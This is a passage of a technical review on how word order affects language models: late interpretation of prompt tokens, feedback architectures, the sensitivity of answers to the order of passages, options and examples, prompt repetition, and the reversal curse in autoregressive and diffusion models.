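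The Qwen result has another possible explanation. If the model has finished reading the image by layer 25, it makes no difference which state is used there, so the test can't show whether the early state was good enough. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In three other models, replacing the computation at image positions with an average did little harm in many early and late layers but much more in the middle ones. This resembles the critical window for words, though it doesn't explain why early states should improve performance.

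For some text tasks, a model can still read what it needs from the prompt in the upper half of its layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) examined how Qwen3-8B copies a name from its prompt. Two groups of layers in the upper half of the model were enough to extract the name, and the model could not extract it without them. Geva and colleagues likewise found that information about a subject reaches the last position in the middle-to-upper layers. A model may need the meaning of "bank" early to judge whether an ATM is likely, but may be able to fetch a name just before writing it. If so, an interpretation that finishes at layer 25 would come too late for the ATM question but in time for the copying task.

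### Models that send late results back to early layers

If late interpretation causes the errors, a model should make fewer of them when its early layers can use what its late layers have computed. A looped transformer allows this to some extent. Once the first loop has settled the meaning of "bank", the model can use that meaning to process the question from the start of the second loop. However, Mozer and colleagues point out that looping doesn't remove the limit. All positions go through the loops together, so when each update in a long series depends on the previous one, it still has to happen later than that one, and eventually the loops run out.

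They favour designs that pass information from deep layers at one token to shallow layers at the next. Thinking also does this, but they consider it wasteful for tasks like working out the meaning of a word, which people do without deliberating. The main drawback of such feedback is that training can no longer process all positions in parallel. They suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the feedback late, as Wang and colleagues do in the model that returns its top state to the first layer.

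Several other designs from 2026 take the state from different layers. *T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds middle-layer states of the previous token into earlier layers of the current one. It outperformed ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, both in language modelling and after fine-tuning on multi-hop reasoning. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reuses a state from a high layer as a memory for the next token, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes on the outputs of individual attention and MLP steps. In these designs the feedback comes from the token just before, so the meaning of "bank" would have to be carried from token to token until it is needed to answer the question. In Fan and colleagues' 2020 feedback model, by contrast, every layer could attend directly to all earlier tokens.

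Feedback can also work in a model whose original parameters stay fixed. A method called Recirculation, which Mozer and other researchers introduced in August 2026, adds a scaled copy of a deep state to an earlier layer. Ye and colleagues compared this with adding only what the intervening layers had contributed:

Δ = h(i, s) − h(i, d)

Here s is again the later layer and d the earlier one. They tested four models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Adding the full late state lowered perplexity by 3.5–3.8%, and adding only the difference between the late and early states lowered it by 5.1–7.8%. Adding a second copy of the early state brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the later layers' computation.

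Ye and colleagues then trained a small component to choose which differences to send back and how strongly. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 to 2.3 points over eight reasoning benchmarks, and by 4.7 points on multi-hop questions. This version runs the same tokens through the model again, so the gains reflect both better order and extra computation. Another version, which runs each token only once and sends the results of earlier text to the lower layers at later tokens, kept most of the gains and took only 2–8% longer to generate text. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making late results available sooner. The benchmarks did not measure misread words, but the question pairs about banks and bows could test whether this kind of feedback also prevents those errors.

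## The order and wording of the prompt

Because of the causal mask, a model processes whichever comes first, the passage or the question, without access to the other. Only experiments can show which order leads to worse answers.

### One question in two orders

Suppose the passage is "The key was in the drawer until Ana moved it to the shed", the question is "Where is the key now?", and the options are "A: drawer" and "B: shed". The table shows which parts of the prompt can affect the states.

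| Order | States of the passage | States of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | The passage so far | The passage, the question and the options so far |
| Question, options, passage | The question, the options and the passage so far | The question and the options so far |

When the passage comes before the options, the state at "shed" in option B can record that the key ended up there. The last position then only has to find the option with that record. When the passage comes after the options, the state at "shed" is the same whether Ana moved the key to the shed or to the car, so a later position has to match the option with the evidence.

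In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four multiple-choice tests of reading and reasoning. The models averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which is about what they scored with no passage at all.

The models could repeat the options slightly more often with the passage last (94.7%) than with the passage first (93.5%), so they had not forgotten them. Showing them five solved examples in the unfavourable order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The accuracy gap between the two orders almost disappeared in models without a strict causal mask. It was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and near zero for Dream, a language model that generates text by diffusion. Older BERT-type models also showed no gap, but they seem to have answered close to chance, so their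 result means little. FalconMamba, which uses no attention but still reads from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points.

Ok and Lee also copied the options' states from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points, or about two-fifths of the gap between the two orders. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. With the passage first, blocking the options' attention to the passage lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% for the passage-last order, where the options can't attend to the passage either, so the block must also have hurt accuracy in some other way.

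The mask explains why the order matters, but it may not explain why one order is so much better. Ok and Lee argue that with the passage last, the model has to compare the options with the evidence in a single step at the last position. The scheduling rule doesn't require this, because the word "shed" in the passage now comes after option B and the model could do the matching there. The models apparently make little use of this route, perhaps because most of their training text puts passages before questions. Ok and Lee tried to rule out such learned habits by showing that base models and instruction-tuned models have the same gap, but both learned from the same pretraining text. The mask also applies to all four options in the same way, yet the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was A and 9.9 points when it was D.

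The effect also appears in larger models and in free-text answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last, and the difference shrank to 2.0 points when the model reasoned step by step. Ten smaller models also gave better free-text answers when the evidence came before the question. With four distracting passages in the prompt, the difference was 15 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

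For the 21 small models, step-by-step reasoning halved the gap to 7.5 points, but accuracy fell to 58.1% with the passage first and 50.6% with the passage last. Ok and Lee scored these answers differently, which may account for part of the drop. The Gemini result is therefore better evidence that reasoning fixes the problem.

The question's position does not matter in every test. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) put the question both before and after the passage for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and accuracy hardly changed. On HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts, GPT-4o mini scored 56% with the question in both places and 58% with the standard prompt. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63% with both prompts. The order may matter less here because these questions have no answer options to compare with the passage, although Ok and Lee did find a gap for free-text answers in smaller models.

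### The order of premises, answer options and examples

A logic problem may state a premise before another premise that the model needs in order to use it. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 performance drops of over 30% when the premises did not follow the order of the reasoning steps.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the facts changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but the original lists were already in random order, so the test only compared one random order with another. A model could also answer from a single fact about either person, without following the chain. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning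 Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that even reasoning models are sensitive to the order of clauses in every type of puzzle it tested. In one type, models did better with a random order than with the systematic one, perhaps because the systematic order put related clauses next to each other, which suggested a misleading pattern.

The order of answer options can change a model's choice even when the question needs no passage. An example in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four arrangements of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. The model had stored the right answer, but its bias toward the letter A was stronger. In the other three arrangements, "heat" had 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the wrong answer at A had the rest. Each of those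 arrangements had a different wrong answer at A, so "heat" easily has the highest total probability across all four.

According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that reordering the answer options produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75%. Li, Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), using MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They ran the whole test four times, once with every right answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst runs, in percentage points.

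| Model | Direct answering | Direct answering with five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The effect is much smaller in large models, and reasoning reduces it in most of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to think at length are almost immune. But GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 8.1 points when the prompt contained five examples with written reasoning. In Chinese, its gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

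*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. The results changed for 0.5–6.2% of questions in frontier models and 25–30% in small ones, and about as many answers became right as became wrong. The study attributes the changes to random variation. This balance doesn't rule out a preference for a letter, because a model that favours A also gains some points and loses others when the options move. The models' roughly equal use of each letter is better evidence against such a preference.

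Thinking doesn't always remove the effect of order when a model compares two long texts. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research design from a version with a flaw, and they often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. In such cases, the explanation for the correct choice usually named the real flaw (92% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6), so the models could usually recognise the flaw, but whether they acted on it depended on the order. When the original came second, several models were less confident and thought for longer, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

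Prompts often contain solved examples before the question, and their order matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, recall that in 2021 GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order of the examples changed. In their own experiment, they gave 15 models ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 points across orders of the same set, and 2.25 points across different sets in the same order. The order therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders of the same set typically differ by about six points.

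This is far less than the older figures, but newer models are still affected. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than most of the others, at 2.34 points. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so no order works in general. Earlier examples can't draw on later ones in any order, and the experiment didn't examine the models' internals, so it doesn't show whether late interpretation or some other bias is responsible.

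### Evidence at the start, in the middle or at the end

A simple counting task shows how much weight a model gives to each piece of evidence. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models one letter per turn and then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Each model answered twice from the same conversation, once directly and once after thinking.

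If the targets are A and B, let x be +1 for each A and −1 for each B. Xue and colleagues fitted the equation

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

where y is how strongly the model prefers A to B at the end, and each w is the weight of the letter at that position. A model that counts correctly gives every letter the same weight. In direct answering, the first letters had a little influence, those in the middle had hardly any, and the last ones had a great deal. The probability of the right answer was about as low as for an uninformed guess. With thinking, the weights were nearly equal and the answers were better.

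The position that produced the answer attended mostly to the first and last letters with or without thinking, so thinking did not work by spreading attention more evenly. In the transcripts that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went through the letters again, wrote down the totals, and then used them to answer.

The order of computation doesn't force the error, because the last position could attend equally to all the letters and obtain the difference in one step. A running count would need one update after another, and 40 updates in a row could use up the layers, but the model doesn't have to count this way. Xue and colleagues did not test whether the hidden states contained a correct count that wasn't used in the answer. The models they tested used at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger ones may do better when answering directly.

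In other tasks, earlier evidence counts for more than recent evidence. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) put many items into one prompt and varied the position of those that carried the majority label. Models were generally most accurate when these items came first, and often did worse than random guessing when they came in the middle or at the end. The best and worst arrangements differed by at least 40 points for every model, and by about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick.

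The best-known position effect in long prompts is "lost in the middle", which Nelson Liu and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. Models struggled to use a relevant document placed in the middle of many others. Li and colleagues, who had moved the right option between letters, repeated this test with 20 documents, putting the relevant one in five different positions. In English, the largest difference between positions was 6.8 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions at each position, a difference of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance, so the effect has nearly disappeared for strong models in prompts of this length.

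Longer prompts and less obvious clues are still difficult, at least for older models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on NoLiMa, where the question and the relevant sentence share few words. Accuracy fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens to 17.2% with 32,000. Reordering the input raised these scores to 50.4% and 26.4%, but accuracy still fell by almost half as the prompt grew. On an easier question-answering task, reordering made almost no difference.

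Another approach leaves the original text in place and repeats the relevant passages before the answer. *ReContext* (2026) raised average accuracy across three models from 24% to 30% this way. The repetition adds no new text, but it singles out the relevant passages, so the gain doesn't come from timing alone.

### The same list before or after

A reminder can help or fail depending on where it appears in the conversation. In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (ICML 2026), Li and Wang studied models that had several related items in their prompt and wrote at length about one. The models' later recall of the other items dropped by 11.2 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 24.9 points in the 72B version.

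Li and Wang then gave the models a list of the item names, either before or after they wrote about the one item. In the 72B model, the later list recovered 98% of the lost recall, while the earlier list made recall slightly worse (−5% recovery). In the 7B model, the later list recovered all of the lost recall and the earlier one only about half. The list's content was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from its position.

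With the later list in place, attention to the original items in the late layers was 0.42 times its normal level. Li and Wang conclude that the model draws on the copies in the list instead of the originals. This makes the result weaker evidence for a timing failure than it appears from the contrast between 98% and −5%. The successful list puts the names the model has to recall close to the question, where they may simply be easier to copy.

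### Repeating the prompt

If a model can't interpret early words in the light of later ones, one remedy is to give it the whole prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that repeating the question improved results in most of 112 experiments. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the complete prompt on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

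One test of prompt repetition lists 50 names and then asks, "What's the 25th name?" The model processes the list before the question, so it can't yet use the question to pick out the right name. Repeating the prompt puts a second copy of the list after the first question, and the model can pick out the 25th name as it processes that copy. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on this task from 21% to 97%.

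Leviathan and colleagues designed that task to show the method at its best, but they also tested it on five standard benchmarks of science, general knowledge and mathematics. They ran the multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, for 70 combinations of model and test in all. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of them and significantly worsened results in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only about three or four significant gains and as many losses. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the scheduling rule predicts.

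Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the benefit depends on what the extra tokens contain. But this test doesn't show whether the second copy helps because of better order or because it gives the model another chance to process meaningful words.

Repeating the prompt lets every word draw on the whole prompt, but it still can't return a result computed in a late layer to the lower layers.

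When the models reasoned step by step, repetition brought 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 results without a clear difference. Hao, Li and colleagues document in *Echoes as Anchors* that reasoning models often restate the question on their own before they start to solve it, so a second copy in the prompt adds little. Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025, so the size of the gains may differ for current models.

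Later work suggests that most of the prompt doesn't need repeating. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to select the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text, and repeated only these at the end of the prompt. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Prompt | Average over seven benchmarks | MMLU | Long prompts, 16,000 tokens |
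|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 66.9% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| Repeated in full | 68.5% | 60.3% | 72.3% |
| Selected tokens repeated | 68.3% | 63.2% | 73.2% |

For the first two columns of results, the method repeated just 15% of the tokens. Repeating randomly chosen tokens helped much less. But the added text also instructs the model to pay attention to the key tokens, and some of the gain may come from that instruction.

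Full repetition lowered the MMLU scores of Qwen and a Gemma 4 model but slightly raised that of a Llama model. Repetition is therefore not a safe default for every small model. Leviathan and colleagues found no significant losses in direct answering, but they tested larger models and a different version of MMLU.

Which part of the prompt is repeated also matters. *Asking Again and Again* found no real gain from asking the question three or five times, whereas the models Ok and Lee tested improved when the options appeared again after the passage. Repetition seems to help most when the first copy comes before information the model needs to process it.

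### What a change of wording can change

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a question but change how the model computes the answer, for example by moving the subject. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the model's state at "Lennon" can already include information from the word "spouse". In "John Lennon's spouse is", "spouse" comes after "Lennon", so the model has to combine the person and the relation at a later position.

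Wording also affects how the text splits into tokens. A misspelled name may become several unfamiliar fragments, which the model then has to assemble into the name before it can recall anything about the person. Other changes in wording make the question ambiguous. The answer to "Where did Oasis first play?" could be the city of Manchester or the Boardwalk club.

Finally, rewording the prompt can change the kind of answer the model gives, as when Llama 2 replied that Isaac Barrow's field was "not clear". It is hard to tell from the output alone whether the model failed to recall the fact or interpreted the task differently.

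Earlier studies often found large effects of this kind. Ok and Lee cite 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to punctuation, spacing, labels and layout were enough to alter accuracy considerably. Calderon and colleagues reached a different conclusion with WikiProfile, which asks about each fact both in wording close to Wikipedia's and in everyday language.

They compared the two wordings for 13 models, with and without thinking, on four kinds of question. None of the 104 comparisons showed a significant difference in the share of questions the model passed. They conclude that phrasing doesn't explain why models fail to recall stored facts on their benchmark.

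This is good evidence that wording has no large average effect on clear questions, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. Because the correction for multiple testing covered 104 comparisons, a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.00009. If the tests treated the two wordings as independent samples of about 2,150 questions each, they could have missed a difference of up to about five points in one model.

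The comparison also used only total scores, so it doesn't show whether the model answered the same questions correctly with both wordings. If a rewording turns 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right, the total doesn't change. Jiang and Zhai's test, which used questions about people standing in line, shows that this can happen. GPT-5 mini scored 70% with the original facts and 72% with an equivalent version, but in 33% of the pairs it answered only one version correctly.

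WikiProfile's questions were also unusually clean, because Calderon and colleagues filtered out ambiguous ones and asked for short answers. So most of the differences that make a paraphrase risky were absent.

Changing how a relation is worded can have a large effect on accuracy. Jiang and Zhai replaced facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". Compared with reshuffling alone, rewriting all the facts lowered accuracy by 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and by 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%. It then answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. This suggests a bias towards one answer rather than a missing rule or a late computation.

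More reasoning made models much less sensitive to these changes. GPT-5.4 gave matching results for the two versions of a problem in 79.2% of cases with reasoning off and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. But in a separate, harder test with 2,048 names, it scored 94% on one version and 65% on the other, even with high effort.

Some apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, even if the model would normally begin with a sentence. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2024 comparison in which, when the two methods disagreed, written answers changed less than these probabilities after the options were reordered. Some of the older evidence on option order may therefore overstate how unstable models' written answers are.

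However, scoring can't explain every case, because Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.8 points with the passage last even though Ok and Lee scored it by its written choice. A test can also hide position bias if it is too easy, since near-perfect scores leave little room for order to matter. Another study that *Bits or permutations?* cites could detect the bias in four commercial models only on tests where the models scored between about 60 and 95%.

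### Which effects are timing failures

The strict definition of a timing failure covers only facts stored in the model's parameters, but most experiments on order use passages that put the fact in the prompt. The closest match to the strict definition is Leviathan and colleagues' result for science and general knowledge questions with the options first. These questions have no passage, and repeating the prompt only gives the model another chance to process the options, this time after reading the question. Better order and extra computation could each still explain the result.

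| Effect | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Options or question before the passage | The timing problem applied to facts in the prompt, probably made worse by training habits |
| Options before the question, repaired by repetition | Timing failure, perhaps combined with too little computation |
| Preference for a letter or for "yes" | Bias |
| Too much weight on the last letters in a count | Not settled, because the count may never form |
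| Order of premises or solved examples | Not settled |
| List of names that helps only when it comes late | Copies near the question are easier to use |
| Question with two reasonable readings | Ambiguity |
| Next-token probabilities that differ from the written answer | Scoring error |

Patching let Ok and Lee close two-fifths of the gap between the two orders of passage and options, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gap timing explains. The rest could come from states they did not copy, the layers they chose, or a preference for particular letters.

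## Facts learned in one direction and asked in the other

Word order matters in training as well as in the prompt. A model that has learned "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" may be unable to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and showed how complete it can be.

### Invented composers and real parents

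Berglund and colleagues invented people and descriptions, so that no model could have read about them before, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on sentences that linked the two. For 30 people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered new prompts correctly.

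| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and a long description is harder to match than a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned a weak association, so the researchers gave the models a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuning runs across four model sizes. The training data also described a third group of people in both orders, which might have taught the models that such facts are reversible, but neither this nor a training set more than ten times as large helped.

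The same models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. After three solved examples, almost all of them did so every time, and even the smallest, with 350 million parameters, never scored below 96%. They can therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", but they can't retrieve A from their parameters when the prompt contains only B.

To look for the same effect in real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of these questions, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked ten times for a child of each parent, and at least one reply named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

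This test is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. The pairs also came from GPT-4's correct answers to the first question, so its score on the second was bound to be lower. GPT-4 may have avoided some questions about private individuals, but Llama 1 models without chat training showed a similar difference in scores, so avoidance can't be the main reason for the gap.

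### Why the reverse link stays weak

Suppose the training text says "Alice's husband is Bob". Next-token training lowers

−log p(Bob | Alice's husband is)

which changes the parameters so that "Alice" and "husband" lead to "Bob". Nothing in this sentence requires the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob", because "Alice" comes first. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice, but has no reason to do the opposite.

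Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed attention can't reverse facts it was trained on in only one direction. The model learns how much each input word raises the score of each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises Bob's score when the input is "Alice". When the input is "Bob" and the question asks for his wife, every woman in the training data gets the same score, so the model can only guess.

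Large models have many more layers, but attempts to edit their stored facts support the same conclusion. Some editing methods change the MLP parameters so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reports that published methods of this kind for ordinary language models improved accuracy on reversed questions by less than three percentage points.

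The next-token objective doesn't favour either direction. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, shows mathematically that training on a text and training on its mirror image are essentially the same problem. A model trained on mirrored text should therefore have the opposite weakness, and the asymmetry must come from the order in which people write facts.

One repair is to train the model on each text both forwards and backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, keeping the words of names and other chosen phrases in their original order. With the same amount of computation, their models did far better on reversed questions than standard ones. But the method supplies the missing direction as training data, so the improvement doesn't show that a standard model had already stored the facts in that direction.

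### Models trained to fill in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns by restoring randomly hidden words, and it can use the words on both sides of each blank. For the sentence about Alice, it is sometimes given "___'s husband is Bob" and has to fill in "Alice". This trains the link from Bob to Alice, but with Bob after the blank rather than before it, as in "Bob's wife is ___".

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how learning in the first arrangement can help in the second. In their one-layer model, the word "Bob" at position j adds the following amount to the score of "Alice" at a blank in position i:

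α(i, j) · Y(Alice, Bob)

Y measures how strongly "Bob" supports "Alice" regardless of their positions, but the attention weight α depends on where the two words are. Filling in the blank before "Bob" increases Y, and the model can use the same Y to fill in a blank after "Bob" if the attention weight on his name is large enough. Jeon and colleagues proved that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, given certain assumptions about the model's vectors. They also found patterns consistent with the theory in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, though their proof doesn't cover such models.

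The theory explains why the reversal curse is weaker in diffusion models, but it still affects them. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA 8B on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", taught it to answer questions in the same form, and then tested it on other questions.

| Question | Name to retrieve | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B, as in training | 92% |
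| Whose child is A? | B, as in training | 24% |
| Who is B's child? | A, the reverse | 47% |
| Whose parent is B? | A, the reverse | 25% |

Rewording the question without changing its direction hurt performance more than one of the two reversals did. Part of the failure may therefore come from the relation, since the model has to treat "child" as the opposite of "parent". Jeon and colleagues' formula covers only the two names, so it can't explain that part of the failure.

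A model that answers in both directions also may not have learned a single two-way fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on facts that the models had seen in only one order. Most of the other facts in the training data, or a substantial share of them, appeared in both orders. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction gave almost no correct reversed answers. Models that filled in blanks using words from both sides scored 60% to 100% on three of the tests. Ordinary left-to-right models trained on a sentence with blanks followed by the complete sentence scored 17% to 99.5%.

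They then repeated the training without ever hiding the first entity, so no example required the model to predict Alice from Bob. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% in all three tests. The original success had therefore depended on direct practice at predicting the first entity from the second, even though the sentences stated each test fact in only one order.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states that the models used for "Alice → Bob" and "Bob → Alice". These states were far apart, although they should have been closely related if the models had stored one fact that they could use in both directions. A simple classifier could not tell whether a step between two states led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts, which in the left-to-right models could be completely unrelated. The results suggest that the models had stored two separate links, although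 the classifier could detect only linear relationships and might have missed a more complicated connection.

This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' theory, although their description of shared storage may suggest otherwise. In their model, two arrangements of the words share Y(Alice, Bob), but the link in the other direction, Y(Bob, Alice), is a separate number. Editing experiments on large diffusion models also agree with this. Guo and colleagues had to make a separate edit for each direction. With both edits, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

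### A repair without reversed facts

Ma and colleagues created a reverse link without showing the model any reversed facts or changing how it learns. They adapted the identity bridge, a set of repetition examples that Lin, Chen and Xu had used to help small models chain two facts. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on facts about 100 invented couples. Besides "Alice's husband is Bob", the training data included statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These statements are true whoever is married to whom, so they add no information about the couples.

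The model's accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%. It was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. When the researchers changed the extra statements to the plain "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to answer the reversed questions.

A simplified case with one couple shows why such statements can help. The table lists the scores that a one-layer model gives each answer.

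| | Input "Alice" | Input "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 (repetition) | x (reverse link) |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (repetition) |

The training data fix three of the scores at 1 and leave x open. Gradient descent in this kind of model prefers the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when the columns share one pattern. Here the norm is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

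which is 2.24 if x is 0, and reaches its minimum of 2 if x is 1. The model therefore fills in the reverse link because that makes the whole table simpler. Without the repetition examples, only the forward fact needs a score, and the smallest table has zeros everywhere else, including at x. Ma and colleagues' proof covers any number of couples, but it assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

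The real model also learned an unwanted shortcut, which was to copy the name after "the wife of", because this had worked in the repetition examples. Early in training, it almost always answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The repair is far from complete, but it shows that a left-to-right model can hold a reverse link it has never read. The repair changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't reveal a link that was already there.

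### Reversed questions in WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues were more optimistic about what models store. In WikiProfile, a direct question asks for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. In direct answering, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The gap remained when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

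In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

Multiple-choice results can't show that a model can recall a fact in reverse, because the model can check a listed answer in the forward direction. In the Love and Money example, the article names the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, and the reverse question asks for the band. If Love and Money is among the options, the model can recall that band's bassist and compare him with the one in the question. Without the options, it would have to recall the band from Paterson's name.

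An earlier experiment suggests that models work this way. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented people, then asked the models both open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

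| Order in training | Open, asked for the description | Open, asked for the name | Multiple choice, asked for the description | Multiple choice, asked for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 94.4% | 2.7% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 4.9% | 86.1% | 28.1% | 31.4% |

The first row looks like an extreme version of the WikiProfile result. The model almost never produced the name, but usually picked it correctly from four options. In the second row, the model could produce the name without help, but rarely did better than chance when the same name appeared in a list.

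Forward checking explains both rows if the model starts from the names. In the first row, the model can recall a description from each name and compare it with the question. In the second, it can't recall the descriptions from the names, because training only taught it to go from descriptions to names. If learning a fact in either order stored a two-way association, the model should have recognised the answers in both rows. The second row also rules out the idea that the model picks the name that appeared near the description in training.

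Lin and colleagues found further signs that models start from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and the subject of that fact was a name in 71–100% of cases. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and chose him, although the training text gave Uriah Hawthorne as the composer. Measurements of which words most influenced the answer also pointed to names. Lin and colleagues nevertheless interpret the successes in the first row much as Calderon and colleagues do, as evidence that models understand the equivalence and fail only at backward recall.

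However, models don't automatically do forward checking. In the second row, the question gave a name and the options were descriptions, so the model could have worked from each description to its name, as it had in training, but it scored only 28.1%. The objection therefore applies most clearly to WikiProfile's reverse questions whose options are names, as in the Love and Money example.

The wrong options may also be easier to eliminate in the reverse questions. In that example, one of them is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the founders' previous band. The direct version has no such hint, since all four options are names of musicians. If such hints are common, they could hide a real disadvantage.

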